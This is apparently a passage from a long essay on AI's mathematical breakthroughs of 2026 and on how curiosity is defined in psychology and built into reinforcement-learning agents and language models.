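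A valid proof can also be nearly useless as an explanation. Torres reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026) that Alpöge released no written paper because the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had spent years trying to prove the Unique Games Conjecture, read OpenAI's proof of it on the night it came out. In messages that Aaronson quotes in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Moshkovitz described the central construction as "some alien craziness" and the paper as too badly written to read without AI help. This is roughly what one would expect from training against a checker, which rewards correctness but not clarity.

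### Many attempts at once

A checker also makes it worthwhile to run many agents in parallel. If each attempt at a problem has one chance in a thousand of succeeding, and the attempts are independent, at least one of a hundred attempts will succeed about 10% of the time, and at least one of 10,000 will succeed almost always. But those 10,000 attempts will produce about ten correct proofs and 9,990 wrong ones. A computer can use Lean to find the correct ones, which somebody would otherwise have to find by reading them all.

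Real agents do worse than this arithmetic implies because they share the same weights and so tend to make the same mistakes. But they can also divide up a problem. Once one agent has proved an intermediate result and the checker has accepted it, the others can build on it without trusting the agent that produced it.

Even without Lean, having models check one another's work helps. In June 2026 a group of mathematicians ran the second round of First Proof, a test of ten research problems. Howlett reports in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (2026) that ChatGPT-5.5 Pro got four or five of the problems right. A system from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University got six or seven using the same model, but let it consult a "council" of other models, including Claude and Gemini, when it got stuck. The scores are ranges because of disagreement over which flaws were minor. The graders, experts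 who spent two days at Harvard, also had to read a great deal of rubbish.

### The results of 2026

First Proof was a reasonable guide to publicly available models in June, but it was soon out of date. By July, Anthropic's model Fable had helped to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture is that if a polynomial map's Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant, another polynomial map can undo it. The counterexample shows that this is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it.

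In August, OpenAI announced that an internal version of its model Astra had solved ten major open mathematics problems. The tokens needed to find the solutions would have cost roughly $2,000 at an existing model's prices, according to the company's statement in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. People then used the same model to prepare the manuscripts.

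On 8 September OpenAI published a much more expensive result, a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. It shows that a smooth outside force can drive a fluid to infinite speed. Live Science reported that about 10,000 agents had worked on it. The agents needed 88 hours, but Awan (2026), in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?*, stresses the human research that came before. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. Williams reports that on 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge released a stronger result that needs no outside force. AI assisted heavily with that proof too.

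The October release involved much less human guidance. OpenAI said that a single agent had produced almost all of the 372 results from a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). Leech and colleagues estimate that a typical result took about three hours of ordinary computing, worth very roughly $100 to $1,000, which is too little for another swarm of 10,000 agents. OpenAI counted 63% of the problems in the release as fully solved, but within days it had to withdraw three proofs and repair 14 others. It had posed about 4,000 problems, so the model made no reported progress on more than 90% of them.

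People did far more on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge announced on 20 November after months of work with Claude. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge started the search in a simpler setting, then moved it to another where two ideas looked as if they could be combined, and Claude made an important suggestion towards the end. Both deserve credit, and Alpöge says that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

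The invariant subspace problem was closer to the October pattern. It asks whether every bounded linear operator on a Hilbert space maps some smaller closed subspace into itself, apart from trivial cases. A Hilbert space here is an infinite-dimensional relative of ordinary space. On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, with a counterexample. The mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras reported that an internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed the proof checkers.

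*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), by djbinder, ranks open problems by how often mathematical papers mention them. Mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months, during the wave of AI results. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the best single year had four. Frequency of mention is a crude measure of importance, but it does not depend on which problems AI companies choose to advertise.

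Premise 1 is therefore true of finding proofs. Mathematicians are still better than AI at explaining them, and at the start of December neither people nor machines had solved most open problems.

### Proofs and counterexamples

Three of the four best-known results, all except the Riemann hypothesis, refute a claim by constructing a counterexample. One could therefore play them down by arguing that AI may be good at searching for strange objects but much less good at the sustained argument needed to prove that something always holds.

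The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers considered this idea in August, when it looked more plausible than it does now. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, Gowers (2026) agreed that almost all of the most famous problems models had solved by then were settled by counterexamples, though models could also prove difficult statements. But he pointed out that "counterexample" is surprisingly hard to define. Ivan Vinogradov proved in 1937 that every odd number beyond some point N is the sum of three primes. One could call N a counterexample to the claim that the exceptions go on forever. Nobody does, because all the work went into an argument about an arbitrary large number, and N was an afterthought. A useful definition has to depend on where the difficulty lay as well as on the statement's logical form.

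Gowers also asked why language models in particular should be good at counterexamples. One possible reason is that counterexamples are often easy to check, as the Jacobian one was, which would suit a system that makes many attempts. Later figures make an explanation less necessary. Among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, against a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues classed 78 of OpenAI's 372 results, or 21%, as counterexamples. The exact percentages depend on the definitions Gowers asked about, but they would have to be badly wrong to support the idea that language models are especially good at counterexamples.

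Gowers also argued that if models were better than people at every aspect of mathematics, their speed should have produced a flood of results, which had not happened by August. The flood came two months later, so the argument is already out of date. Gowers had said he expected this to happen to the post.

Models seem to have strengths that apply to both proofs and counterexamples. The First Proof organisers saw them find obscure references and persistently try familiar techniques in new settings. In one case a model carried out a strategy that the problem's authors had thought of but found too tedious to pursue. Such laborious work can also produce surprising connections. Roman Sauer, one of the mathematicians who sent reactions to Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), has a favourite trick of replacing a geometric space with an object from a different branch of mathematics.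 OpenAI's model used it in two of the October solutions, to problems that Sauer thought "could not be farther apart".

### Whether training adds abilities or sharpens them

Since a model can learn only if some of its attempts succeed, this kind of training might merely make it more reliable at what it could already do. Yang Yue and colleagues tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025) by comparing models before and after training on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. They used pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. The trained models did better when k was small, but the original models caught up and usually overtook them when k reached the dozens or hundreds.

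For example, suppose a test has two problems, and training makes a model excellent at problem A, but the model loses its ability to approach problem B.

| Model | Success on A, per try | Success on B, per try | Average with 1 try | Average with 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 5% | 7.5% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues concluded that the training made good answers more frequent but narrowed the models' range of reasoning and added nothing new to it. A model's range did grow when it was trained on reasoning written by a stronger model.

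One reply was that pass@k overstates the untrained model's ability, because with hundreds of tries a model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Xumeng Wen and colleagues, 2025) used another language model to check the reasoning and counted an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct. By this measure, the trained model kept its lead on competition mathematics even with many tries. The measure depends on how accurately the second model checks the reasoning, but the objection to pass@k seems right, especially for problems whose answers are small whole numbers.

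Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) replied in *ProRL* by training a small model for longer, more than 2,000 steps, on a mixture of mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction-following. It learned to solve some tasks that the original model failed however many tries it had. The gains were largest where the original model had been weakest. On some tasks that it already did well, the range of problems it could solve hardly grew or even shrank. So the findings of Yue and colleagues may be accurate for short training on familiar problems without showing a limit of the method.

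The dispute also depends on a distinction between sharpening an existing skill and creating a new one, which breaks down for long tasks. A language model gives every possible text some probability above zero, so in principle even an untrained model can write any proof, given enough tries. But if a model gets each step of a 100-step proof right half the time, it will complete the proof about once in 10³⁰ attempts, which in practice means never. If training raises its reliability to 99% per step, it will succeed 37% of the time. That change looks like a sharpened skill when measured by single steps and a new ability when measured by whole proofs. For a proof as long as Alpöge's, the second description is more useful.

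### How far the strength carries

The ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet co-founded, takes a restrictive view of what reasoning models can do. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3*, published in April 2026 to introduce a test made of games without instructions, argues that these models can automate a field when the model they are built from has enough knowledge of the field and the field supplies exact feedback on what is correct. The foundation infers that a model's reasoning is tied to its knowledge, whereas human reasoning "is *not* bound by domain knowledge". On this view, models still depend on training for specific tasks, even though they now learn chains of reasoning instead of answers.

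Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, draws a more alarming conclusion from much the same observation. In a post quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he argues that the methods should "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", including the work of improving AI. Testable fields include a large part of science and engineering. Software security is an early example, since a researcher can often demonstrate a flaw by triggering it. According to *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), flaws credited to AI account for most of this year's increase in disclosed flaws in cURL and OpenSSL, two widely used pieces of internet software, but only a small share of the increase at Firefox and Microsoft.

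Some evidence suggests that reinforcement learning mostly draws out knowledge a model already has. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from a Cross-Domain Perspective*, Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues (2025) used it to train models on six kinds of problem. The models improved at mathematics, code and science, which are common in the text that models first learn from, even when the reinforcement learning covered other fields. They improved meaningfully at logic puzzles, simulation and reasoning about tables, which are rarer in that text, only when the reinforcement learning included them.

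The evidence for the second condition is weaker. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Maggie Huan and colleagues (2025) examined more than 20 models tuned for reasoning and found that most had improved in mathematics but not much elsewhere. To find out why, they trained one model on mathematics alone in two ways. Training it to imitate worked solutions often made it worse at other tasks, while reinforcement learning improved it at other kinds of reasoning and even at tasks that involve little reasoning. So exact feedback in one field can help in another that has none, and the failures of transfer seem to come partly from the training method. The experiment used a single fairly small model, so I would not put much weight on the size of the effect.

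The October results also count against a strict reading of the foundation's claim. Nobody could have trained a model on proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture, because there were none. More than half of the results came without a complete Lean certificate, so the model could at least write mathematical arguments that no program had fully checked. The model had surely trained on many other proofs, but if that makes its training "task-specific", the term covers all of mathematics, and a human mathematician's education is task-specific in the same sense.

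Human reasoning also depends on knowledge more than the foundation suggests. In the Wason selection task, people choose which of four cards to turn over to find out whether a rule has been broken. Richard Griggs and James Cox (1982) found that almost no students solved a version about letters and numbers, but roughly three-quarters solved one with the same logic about checking the ages of people drinking beer. Models may well depend on familiar material more than people do, but the difference is one of degree. The games in *ARC-AGI-3* are a serious attempt to measure it.

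### Easy questions that models still get wrong

A checker and enough knowledge are not sufficient, because models still have trouble with tasks like counting coffee mugs. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Google, tests models on 544 questions of this kind that are easy for most people. One shows a picture and asks how many of the mugs at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in groups of four close variants.

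The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, and given four tries, they could solve every group. But their average fell to 85.8% when a model had to be right on every try at all four variants. Across all 18 models in the study, the gap between what a model could do at least once and what it did consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. The exam overstates how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept only starting questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong. But it shows that the remaining failures are mostly lapses by models that can answer correctly.

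About 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less there than on text. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a larger test with 2,876 questions that people can answer easily by looking, also finds consistent weaknesses. These questions have short, definite answers that a program could mark, and mugs and letters are familiar subjects. So whether an answer can be checked doesn't by itself determine how well models do. A model that misreads a picture will reason from the wrong facts, and more reasoning won't restore a detail it missed.

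"Uneven" describes this pattern better than "narrow". Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas the best models get nearly all of these easy questions right on the first try and also prove theorems in most branches of mathematics. The ARC Prize Foundation objects to the similar phrase "jagged intelligence" as imprecise, because it hides the dependence on training. But a description of the pattern doesn't have to explain it, and the explanation is still in dispute. Sceptics can fairly say that the range in which AI surpasses the best people is narrow compared with the range in which it is merely useful.

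## What curiosity is, and how it has been built into machines

The training behind AI's mathematical results rewards a model for right answers but not for finding things out, which is closer to what people mean by curiosity. Computer scientists have experimented with rewards for finding things out since 1990, and psychologists have studied curiosity for more than a century.

### Telling curiosity apart from similar behaviour

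Psychologists have no agreed definition of curiosity. Kidd and Hayden (2015), in *The psychology and neuroscience of curiosity*, describe a common modern view that curiosity is internally motivated information-seeking. On this view, someone who looks up why flamingos are pink and will never use the answer is acting out of curiosity, but a gambler who pays to learn the odds before betting is not, because the gambler is after money. *The demand for and avoidance of information* cites several studies in which people made real sacrifices to satisfy their curiosity.

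Curious people look for things they don't yet understand but might. Random variation and novelty-seeking can both look like curiosity. A diner who picks dishes at random will try many of them without wanting to know anything about them. A diner who always orders the least familiar dish is seeking novelty, which is closer to curiosity but still different, because something can be new without containing anything to understand. Every page of random digits is new, for example, but hardly anyone would want to read a second one.

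An internal motive is hard to verify. Kidd and Hayden give the example of a rhesus monkey that works at a colour-discrimination task to earn a look at its surroundings. The monkey may be curious, or it may expect the view to be useful. Kidd and Hayden therefore prefer to define curiosity more loosely, as a drive for information whatever the reason. This is sensible for studying animals, but it includes very simple behaviour. The roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, searches a new patch locally for about 15 minutes and then makes large movements in a new direction. This strategy gathers information as well as food, and a network of three neurons could plausibly carry it out. Few people would doubt that AI agents meet premise 2 if it required no more than this, so the definition worth testing is the narrower one, a desire for information beyond its immediate use.

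The word "immediate" matters here because curiosity may well pay off later. *Reconciling Novelty and Complexity through a Rational Analysis of Curiosity* argues that curiosity is how people approximate the rational policy of making their knowledge as useful as possible. That is compatible with the narrower definition, since the reason people have a drive can differ from what they want when they act on it. For example, people need food for energy, but they usually eat because they are hungry.

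### What makes people curious

In the 1950s and 1960s the psychologist Daniel Berlyne treated curiosity as a drive. As Amayuelas and colleagues summarise his theory, novelty, surprise, complexity and incongruity trigger curiosity by creating conflict or uncertainty, which raises a person's arousal. People look for information that will resolve the conflict or uncertainty when their arousal is too high, and for stimulation when it is too low. Berlyne also distinguished between wanting a particular piece of information and wanting stimulation in general, as bored people do. Monkeys show the first kind of curiosity when they solve mechanical puzzles without a food reward, and rats show the second when they head for the unfamiliar parts of a maze.

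Arousal explains why a strange noise gets attention, but it less obviously explains interest in a crossword clue. Loewenstein (1994) proposed in *The psychology of curiosity* that curiosity is the feeling of deprivation people get when they notice a gap in their knowledge. On this theory, a little knowledge should make people more curious, because somebody who knows nothing about a subject can't see what is missing.

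A trivia-question experiment by Min Jeong Kang and colleagues (2009), which Kidd and Hayden describe, supports this. People were least curious when they had no idea of the answer or were sure of it, and most curious when they had some idea but little confidence. They would even pay to see the answer, though they could have found it for free after the session. *Reconciling Novelty and Complexity* argues that this pattern isn't universal, and that in some environments people should be most curious about whatever is most uncertain. *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity* reviews evidence that curiosity depends on expecting to learn something by looking further, as well as on noticing a gap in one's knowledge.

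### Experiments with children and adults

Some of the best evidence that curiosity differs from novelty-seeking comes from children's play. In *Serious Fun* (2007), the psychologists Laura Schulz and Elizabeth Bonawitz showed preschoolers, whose average age was 57 months, a box with two levers. With some children, the experimenter and the child pressed both levers at once and two toys popped up, so the child couldn't tell which lever worked which toy. Other children saw evidence that made this clear. The experimenter then offered the box again alongside a new one and left the child to play for 60 seconds. Children who had seen clear evidence preferred the new box, as both groups would have if novelty alone had drawn them. Those who had seen ambiguous evidence preferred the old box, and in playing with it they tended to find out what each lever did.

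Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021), in *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, studied how adults divide their time between learning tasks. Their 382 participants played an online game with four families of cartoon monsters. On each turn, a player saw a monster, guessed which of two foods it liked, and found out whether the guess was right. In the easiest family, one visible feature determined the answer. The second added a feature that made no difference, and the third required players to combine two features. In the fourth, the answer was random, so nobody could learn to predict it. Players practised 15 times on each family, then chose freely among the families for 250 turns. Everyone received a flat payment of one dollar. The researchers told 196 of the players to learn as much as possible for a test and gave the other 186 no such goal.

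Even without a goal, 52 of the 186 players mastered all three learnable families, compared with 88 of the 196 who expected a test. But the players who expected a test also wasted more effort, spending 37% of their turns on the random family, against 23% in the other group.

To find out what guided these choices, Ten and colleagues fitted a formula to each player:

U = w_PC · PC + w_LP · LP

U is how attractive a family is to the player at that moment. PC is the player's success rate over the last 15 guesses about the family, and LP, or learning progress, is the change in that rate between the earlier and later guesses. The weights w_PC and w_LP differ between players and can be negative. A player who likes a challenge, for instance, has a negative w_PC. For over 70% of the players in each group, this formula fitted better than one with only PC or only LP, even after a penalty for its extra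 weight.

Ten and colleagues then compared players who mainly followed progress with players who mainly sought out low success rates. Those who followed progress spent less time on the random family, and 64% of them mastered everything learnable, against 35% of the others. This is only a correlation, because nobody assigned the players their strategies. The average weight on progress was close to zero in both groups and varied widely, so some players sought progress but many others seem to have avoided it, a less uniform tendency than the paper's title suggests. In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues found that people were more likely to stay with a sequence of events while they were getting better at predicting it. Novelty also affected where they went next, so people seem to use both progress and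 novelty.

### Reward for prediction error

Machine versions of curiosity use an intrinsic reward, which a system computes for itself rather than receives from a game or a user. Ordinary reinforcement learning then trains the system to seek that reward. The simplest intrinsic reward is surprise: the system predicts what will follow each action and gets a reward equal to its error. As it learns to predict a situation, the reward there shrinks, and other situations become more rewarding by comparison.

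Schmidhuber described a system of this kind in 1990. His *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991) defined curiosity as "the desire to improve a predictor of the reactions of an environment". This is narrower than the psychologists' definitions, but a programmer can implement it.

It took until the 2010s for the idea to work well on images. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, used this reward:

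r_t = (η/2) · ‖φ̂(s_{t+1}) − φ(s_{t+1})‖²

Here s_{t+1} is what the agent sees after its action, φ(s_{t+1}) is a list of numbers summarising it, φ̂(s_{t+1}) is the agent's prediction of that list, and η scales the reward. The double bars and the square mean that the program subtracts one list from the other, squares each difference and adds the squares. If the summary is (1, 0) and the prediction was (0.4, 0.2), the total is 0.36 + 0.04 = 0.4, and with η = 1 the reward is half that, 0.2.

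The agent needs the summary because images are full of irrelevant detail. If the reward came from errors in predicting individual pixels, an agent might watch leaves blowing in the wind forever. Pathak and colleagues therefore trained a network to infer each of the agent's actions from images of the scene before and after it. Leaves don't help identify the action, so the network doesn't learn to represent them.

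They tested the method in a maze based on the shooting game *Doom*, where the only outside reward was for reaching a vest 270 steps away. Agents with the curiosity reward always learned to reach the vest, even when white noise covered 40% of the image, while agents without the reward never did. In *Super Mario Bros.*, an agent with no reward from the game got through more than 30% of the first level. It learned to dodge and kill enemies, possibly because dying early kept it from seeing anything new. It could not get past a pit that takes a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses to cross.

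*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) tested agents driven only by curiosity in 54 environments. Using the same kind of summary as Pathak and colleagues, the agents scored higher than randomly acting ones in 75% of the Atari games, though in some games they did worse. When a curious agent controlled both sides in *Pong*, the rallies became so long that they broke the software running the game. The Atari scores probably overstate how well curiosity works because, as Burda and colleagues acknowledge, game designers tend to put new sights along the route to winning.

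### The noisy television

Rewarding a learner for its prediction errors has a serious flaw, which Schmidhuber pointed out in 1991. If part of the environment is random, the learner can never predict it, so the reward there never shrinks. The standard example is a television that shows random images.

Suppose a learner can watch the television or practise a puzzle. Its error on the television stays at 0.9 forever. Its error on the puzzle also starts at 0.9, but falls to 0.6, then 0.4, then 0.35. One possible reward is the error itself. Another is learning progress, the drop in error since the last check:

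LP_t = e_{t−1} − e_t

The table shows what each reward favours if the learner checks its error on both before choosing.

| Check | Puzzle error | Television error | Error reward favours | Puzzle progress | Television progress | Progress reward favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | Neither | Unknown | Unknown | Neither |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | Television | 0.3 | 0 | Puzzle |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.9 | Television | 0.2 | 0 | Puzzle |
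| 4 | 0.35 | 0.9 | Television | 0.05 | 0 | Puzzle, slightly |

The error-driven learner drops the puzzle as soon as it starts to understand it, and watches television from then on. The progress-driven learner stays with the puzzle, for a smaller reward each time, until another activity gives a larger one. If the error on a second puzzle were falling by 0.1 at each check, the learner would switch after the fourth check, because 0.05 is less than 0.1. If the television were the only alternative, the learner would keep practising until its progress reached zero.

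A progress-driven learner can therefore abandon a puzzle while its error is still 0.35. That is sensible if the rest of the puzzle is impossible, but not if progress would soon resume after a plateau and lead to the solution. Mathematicians may work on a theorem for years without measurable progress, and a learner that followed this simple rule would give up much sooner.

Burda and colleagues put such a television in a virtual maze and gave the agents an action that changed the channel. The television drastically slowed their learning, although some eventually reached the goal consistently. The summaries that Pathak and colleagues designed did not prevent this. Those summaries leave out what the agents' actions don't affect, but *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) notes that they fail when agents can change the channel.

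### Reward for learning progress

In 1991, Schmidhuber proposed rewarding improvement in prediction instead of prediction error. One part of the system predicted the environment, a second part estimated how reliable those predictions were, and the reward was the change in estimated reliability. In a small artificial world with 100 states, some of which behaved randomly, prediction errors on the learnable parts fell up to ten times faster than with random search. The curious system soon concentrated on the states where it could still improve.

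In *Driven by Compression Progress*, Schmidhuber (2008) later restated the idea in terms of data compression. An agent that finds a pattern in its observations can store them in fewer bits, and its reward is the number of bits saved. If a law of gravity reduces a record of falling apples from 5,000 bits to 800, discovering the law gives a reward of 4,200, and applying it again to the same record gives none. A dark room and a screen of white noise are both boring on this account, because the agent has already found the room's patterns and the noise has none.

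Schmidhuber extended the principle to music, art, science and jokes. His evidence was mostly anecdotal, such as noticing "an idiotic grin" in the mirror while learning to juggle, but he also proposed a test of whether people enjoy a task most when their predictions are improving fastest. The monster game came close to that test 13 years later, although it measured what people chose to do, not how much they enjoyed it.

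Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan developed learning progress for robots and then proposed that human brains use it too. *The Curious U* writes their hypothesis as C_i ∝ LP_i, meaning that a person's curiosity about task i is proportional to how fast their competence at it is changing. This is an unusual case of engineers suggesting a theory to psychologists, since researchers first adopted learning progress as a practical way to make machines learn.

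Learning progress is harder to measure than it looks. Errors fluctuate, so a learner whose error on the television fell by chance from 0.93 to 0.88 would seem to have made as much progress as the one finishing the puzzle. Averaging over many attempts helps, but it delays the signal. Pathak and colleagues wrote in 2017 that they knew of no computationally feasible way to measure learning progress, at least for the kind of images their agents faced.

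Researchers also disagree about whether the sign of the change should matter. If the environment changes and a learner's predictions get worse, its progress is negative, so the reward drives it away just when it has something new to learn. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, propose rewarding the size of the change in either direction. This makes averaging even more important, because without it random ups and downs would both earn a reward.

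### Random network distillation

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, went back to rewarding error, but gave the system something else to predict:

i(x) = ‖f̂(x; θ) − f(x)‖²

Here x is the image on the screen, and f is a neural network with random weights that never change. It turns each image into a list of numbers with no particular meaning. A second network, f̂, has weights θ and learns to reproduce those lists for the images the agent has seen. Its error is small on familiar images and large on unfamiliar ones, so the error measures how new an image is. Since f always gives the same list for the same image, the right answer is never random.

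The main test was *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player must avoid traps and collect keys, and rewards can be hundreds of steps apart.

| Player | Average score |
|---|---|
| Agent with no exploration bonus | 2,497 |
| Agent rewarded for errors in predicting what comes next | 400 |
| Agent with random network distillation | 8,152 |
| Average human | 4,753 |

The second agent scored so badly because it had found the equivalent of a noisy television in the game. To stop agents from memorising moves, the researchers had made the game repeat the agent's previous action at random times. Near a doorway, the agent therefore couldn't predict whether its next step would take it through, and it went back and forth between two rooms. The agent with random network distillation often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level, but its training took nearly two billion frames, about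 a year of continuous play at 60 frames per second.

This is novelty-seeking, not curiosity, by the distinction drawn earlier. The reward depends on how unfamiliar an image is, whether or not the agent can learn anything from it. Once the agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often jumped back and forth over a moving skull, perhaps because such dangerous moments were rare in its experience. It was also poor at long-term planning. To finish the level, a player must save two keys for the last two doors instead of using them on easier ones, and the agent did this only occasionally, by chance.

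The method doesn't entirely solve the noisy television problem either. The network's answer for each random image is fixed, but the television keeps showing images the agent has never seen. In *Beyond Surprise* (2023), agents using random network distillation got more reward for watching a noisy television than agents with an added memory for surprises. Only the version with the memory did better than an agent with no bonus, and the margin was small (0.9 to 0.85).

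### Expected information gain

Learning progress is measured after the event. A more ambitious approach is to work out in advance which action will teach the learner most, as a scientist might when choosing an experiment. *Decision, Inference, and Information* describes how researchers came to define curiosity as the drive to maximise expected information gain:

IG = E_o [ D_KL( p(h | o) ‖ p(h) ) ]

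Here p(h) is the probability the learner assigns to hypothesis h before acting, and p(h | o) is the probability it assigns after seeing outcome o. D_KL measures how much the learner's beliefs change, in bits, and E_o averages this over the possible outcomes.

An example with two coins shows how information gain differs from surprise. The learner knows that the first coin is fair. The second is equally likely to be fair or to have heads on both sides. A toss of the first coin has the highest possible average surprise, 1 bit, but it can't change the learner's beliefs, so the information gain is 0. A toss of the second has a three in four chance of heads, so its average surprise is lower, at 0.81 bits. But the result is evidence about which kind of coin it is, and the expected information gain is 0.31 bits. A learner that maximizes surprise will toss the fair coin forever, while one that maximizes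 information gain will toss the second coin until it is nearly certain which kind it has.

This deals with the noisy television in principle, provided the learner has already worked out that the images are random. In practice, it requires a probability for every hypothesis, which is possible for two coins but not for a video game, so real systems use approximations. Neither this formula nor learning progress accounts for what the information is about. Counting the grains in a bucket of sand would yield plenty of bits, yet almost nobody is curious about the result. Human curiosity seems to involve some sense of which facts matter, perhaps because, as *Reconciling Novelty and Complexity* argues, it depends on how useful the knowledge is likely to be.

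### Whether an engineered reward is curiosity

An obvious objection is that none of these systems is really curious, because each just does whatever raises a number that a programmer's formula defines. The usual reply is that evolution built curiosity into humans too. Ancestors who sought out information presumably left more descendants, and nobody today chose to be curious. Kidd and Hayden raise the same problem about the monkey at the colour task. They write that if natural selection has given the monkey a general policy of seeking information, it is hard to say whether its curiosity is "true or ersatz".

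A drive can count as curiosity even if it was built in, because people's curiosity is built in too. This comparison doesn't show that machines with such a drive feel any interest. Schmidhuber also gives a practical reason to build the drive in, because a learner with limited computing power and few outside rewards could take far too long to discover that exploring is useful.

A better objection is that the systems could be curious about very little. A person can be curious about skulls in a video game and then about prime numbers, but an agent trained on *Montezuma's Revenge* responds only to images from that game. Other researchers have since built agents that generate their own goals, and Amayuelas and colleagues have adapted the older work into five conditions for curiosity in language models. But the agents of 2017 and 2018 were as narrow as Deep Blue. They had a version of curiosity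 and gained very little breadth, just as AlphaZero explored without becoming general. Curiosity might still be necessary for general intelligence, or might lead to it only in a system that already knows a great deal, but we can't determine either from the video-game experiments.

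## Whether language models are curious

Language models have far more knowledge than the game-playing agents of 2017 and 2018, but developers rarely give them a built-in drive to find things out. A model could still have picked up something like curiosity from its training text, though in November 2026 Amayuelas and colleagues argued that today's agents have not.

### The fixed-function argument

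A model's weights don't change in use, so it is a fixed function that always gives the same next-token probabilities for the same context. Developers can get more varied output by raising the temperature, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more common. They can also ask for many answers and keep the best, search through a tree of partial answers, or add documents to the context window. These methods change which outputs the program draws or what text the model starts from, but not the function itself. An agent could make a thousand different guesses about its surroundings without understanding them any better.

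The planted-answer experiments by Engländer and colleagues support the point about sampling. They ran the same agent at five temperatures from 0 to 1. It was about equally likely to use the planted answer at each temperature, so more randomness did not make it more responsive to what it found.

But knowing that a language model is a fixed function of its context doesn't tell us whether it learns from that context, because any learning algorithm can be described as a fixed procedure that turns data into predictions. For example, one rule for estimating the chance that a coin lands heads is to add one to the number of heads so far, then divide by the number of tosses plus two. This gives 50% before the first toss and about 79% after 80 heads in 100 tosses. The rule never changes, but its predictions improve because its input contains more evidence.

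Amayuelas and colleagues partly accept this. They judge the whole system, including any notes and programs around the model, and they allow that a system with frozen weights could be curious. Their argument depends mostly on a list of five conditions.

### Five conditions for a curious agent

The paper illustrates the first four conditions with an agent investigating a new material. The table adds invented details to that example and a case for the fifth condition. Suppose the material conducts electricity unusually well, and the agent thinks impurities and crystal structure are equally likely explanations.

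| Condition | What it requires | The new material |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the environment | Predictions about how the surroundings will respond to the agent's actions, not about the agent's own output | The agent predicts a 90% chance that purifying the sample will lower its conductivity if impurities are responsible, and a 10% chance if the structure is |
| Update from interaction | Predictions that improve during the task because of what the agent observes | The conductivity falls, and the agent raises the probability of impurities from 50% to 90% |
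| Act to learn | Actions chosen for what they are likely to teach | The agent purifies the sample instead of weighing it, because both explanations predict the same weight |
| Retain the improvement | Gains that outlast the context window | Weeks later, the agent uses the finding to plan work on a related material, without the original readings |
| Choose what to investigate | A question that comes from the agent | Nobody mentioned conductivity, and the agent decided that it needed explaining |

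An agent that only samples would generate many explanations, test them in arbitrary order and add the failures to its context. It would have no estimate of which experiment was likely to be most informative.

An agent that meets the first four conditions counts as curious about a task that people gave it. Only open-ended curiosity requires the fifth. That seems right, since a chemist can be curious about a material her employer assigned. The fourth condition, retention, is harder to justify. A person who can't form lasting memories might explore an unfamiliar house with great interest and forget all of it by evening. Retention makes curiosity much more useful but doesn't seem necessary for it.

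### Systems that fail, and a few that nearly pass

Curiosity-Driven Exploration, a training method for language models, gives a bonus for responses to which the model assigns a low probability. Another method, CoVo, combines a similar bonus with a reward for consistent lines of reasoning. Amayuelas and colleagues judge that both fail the first condition, because the rewards depend only on the model's own text. Variety may help a model find better answers, but these rewards don't depend on whether its predictions match what happens in the world.

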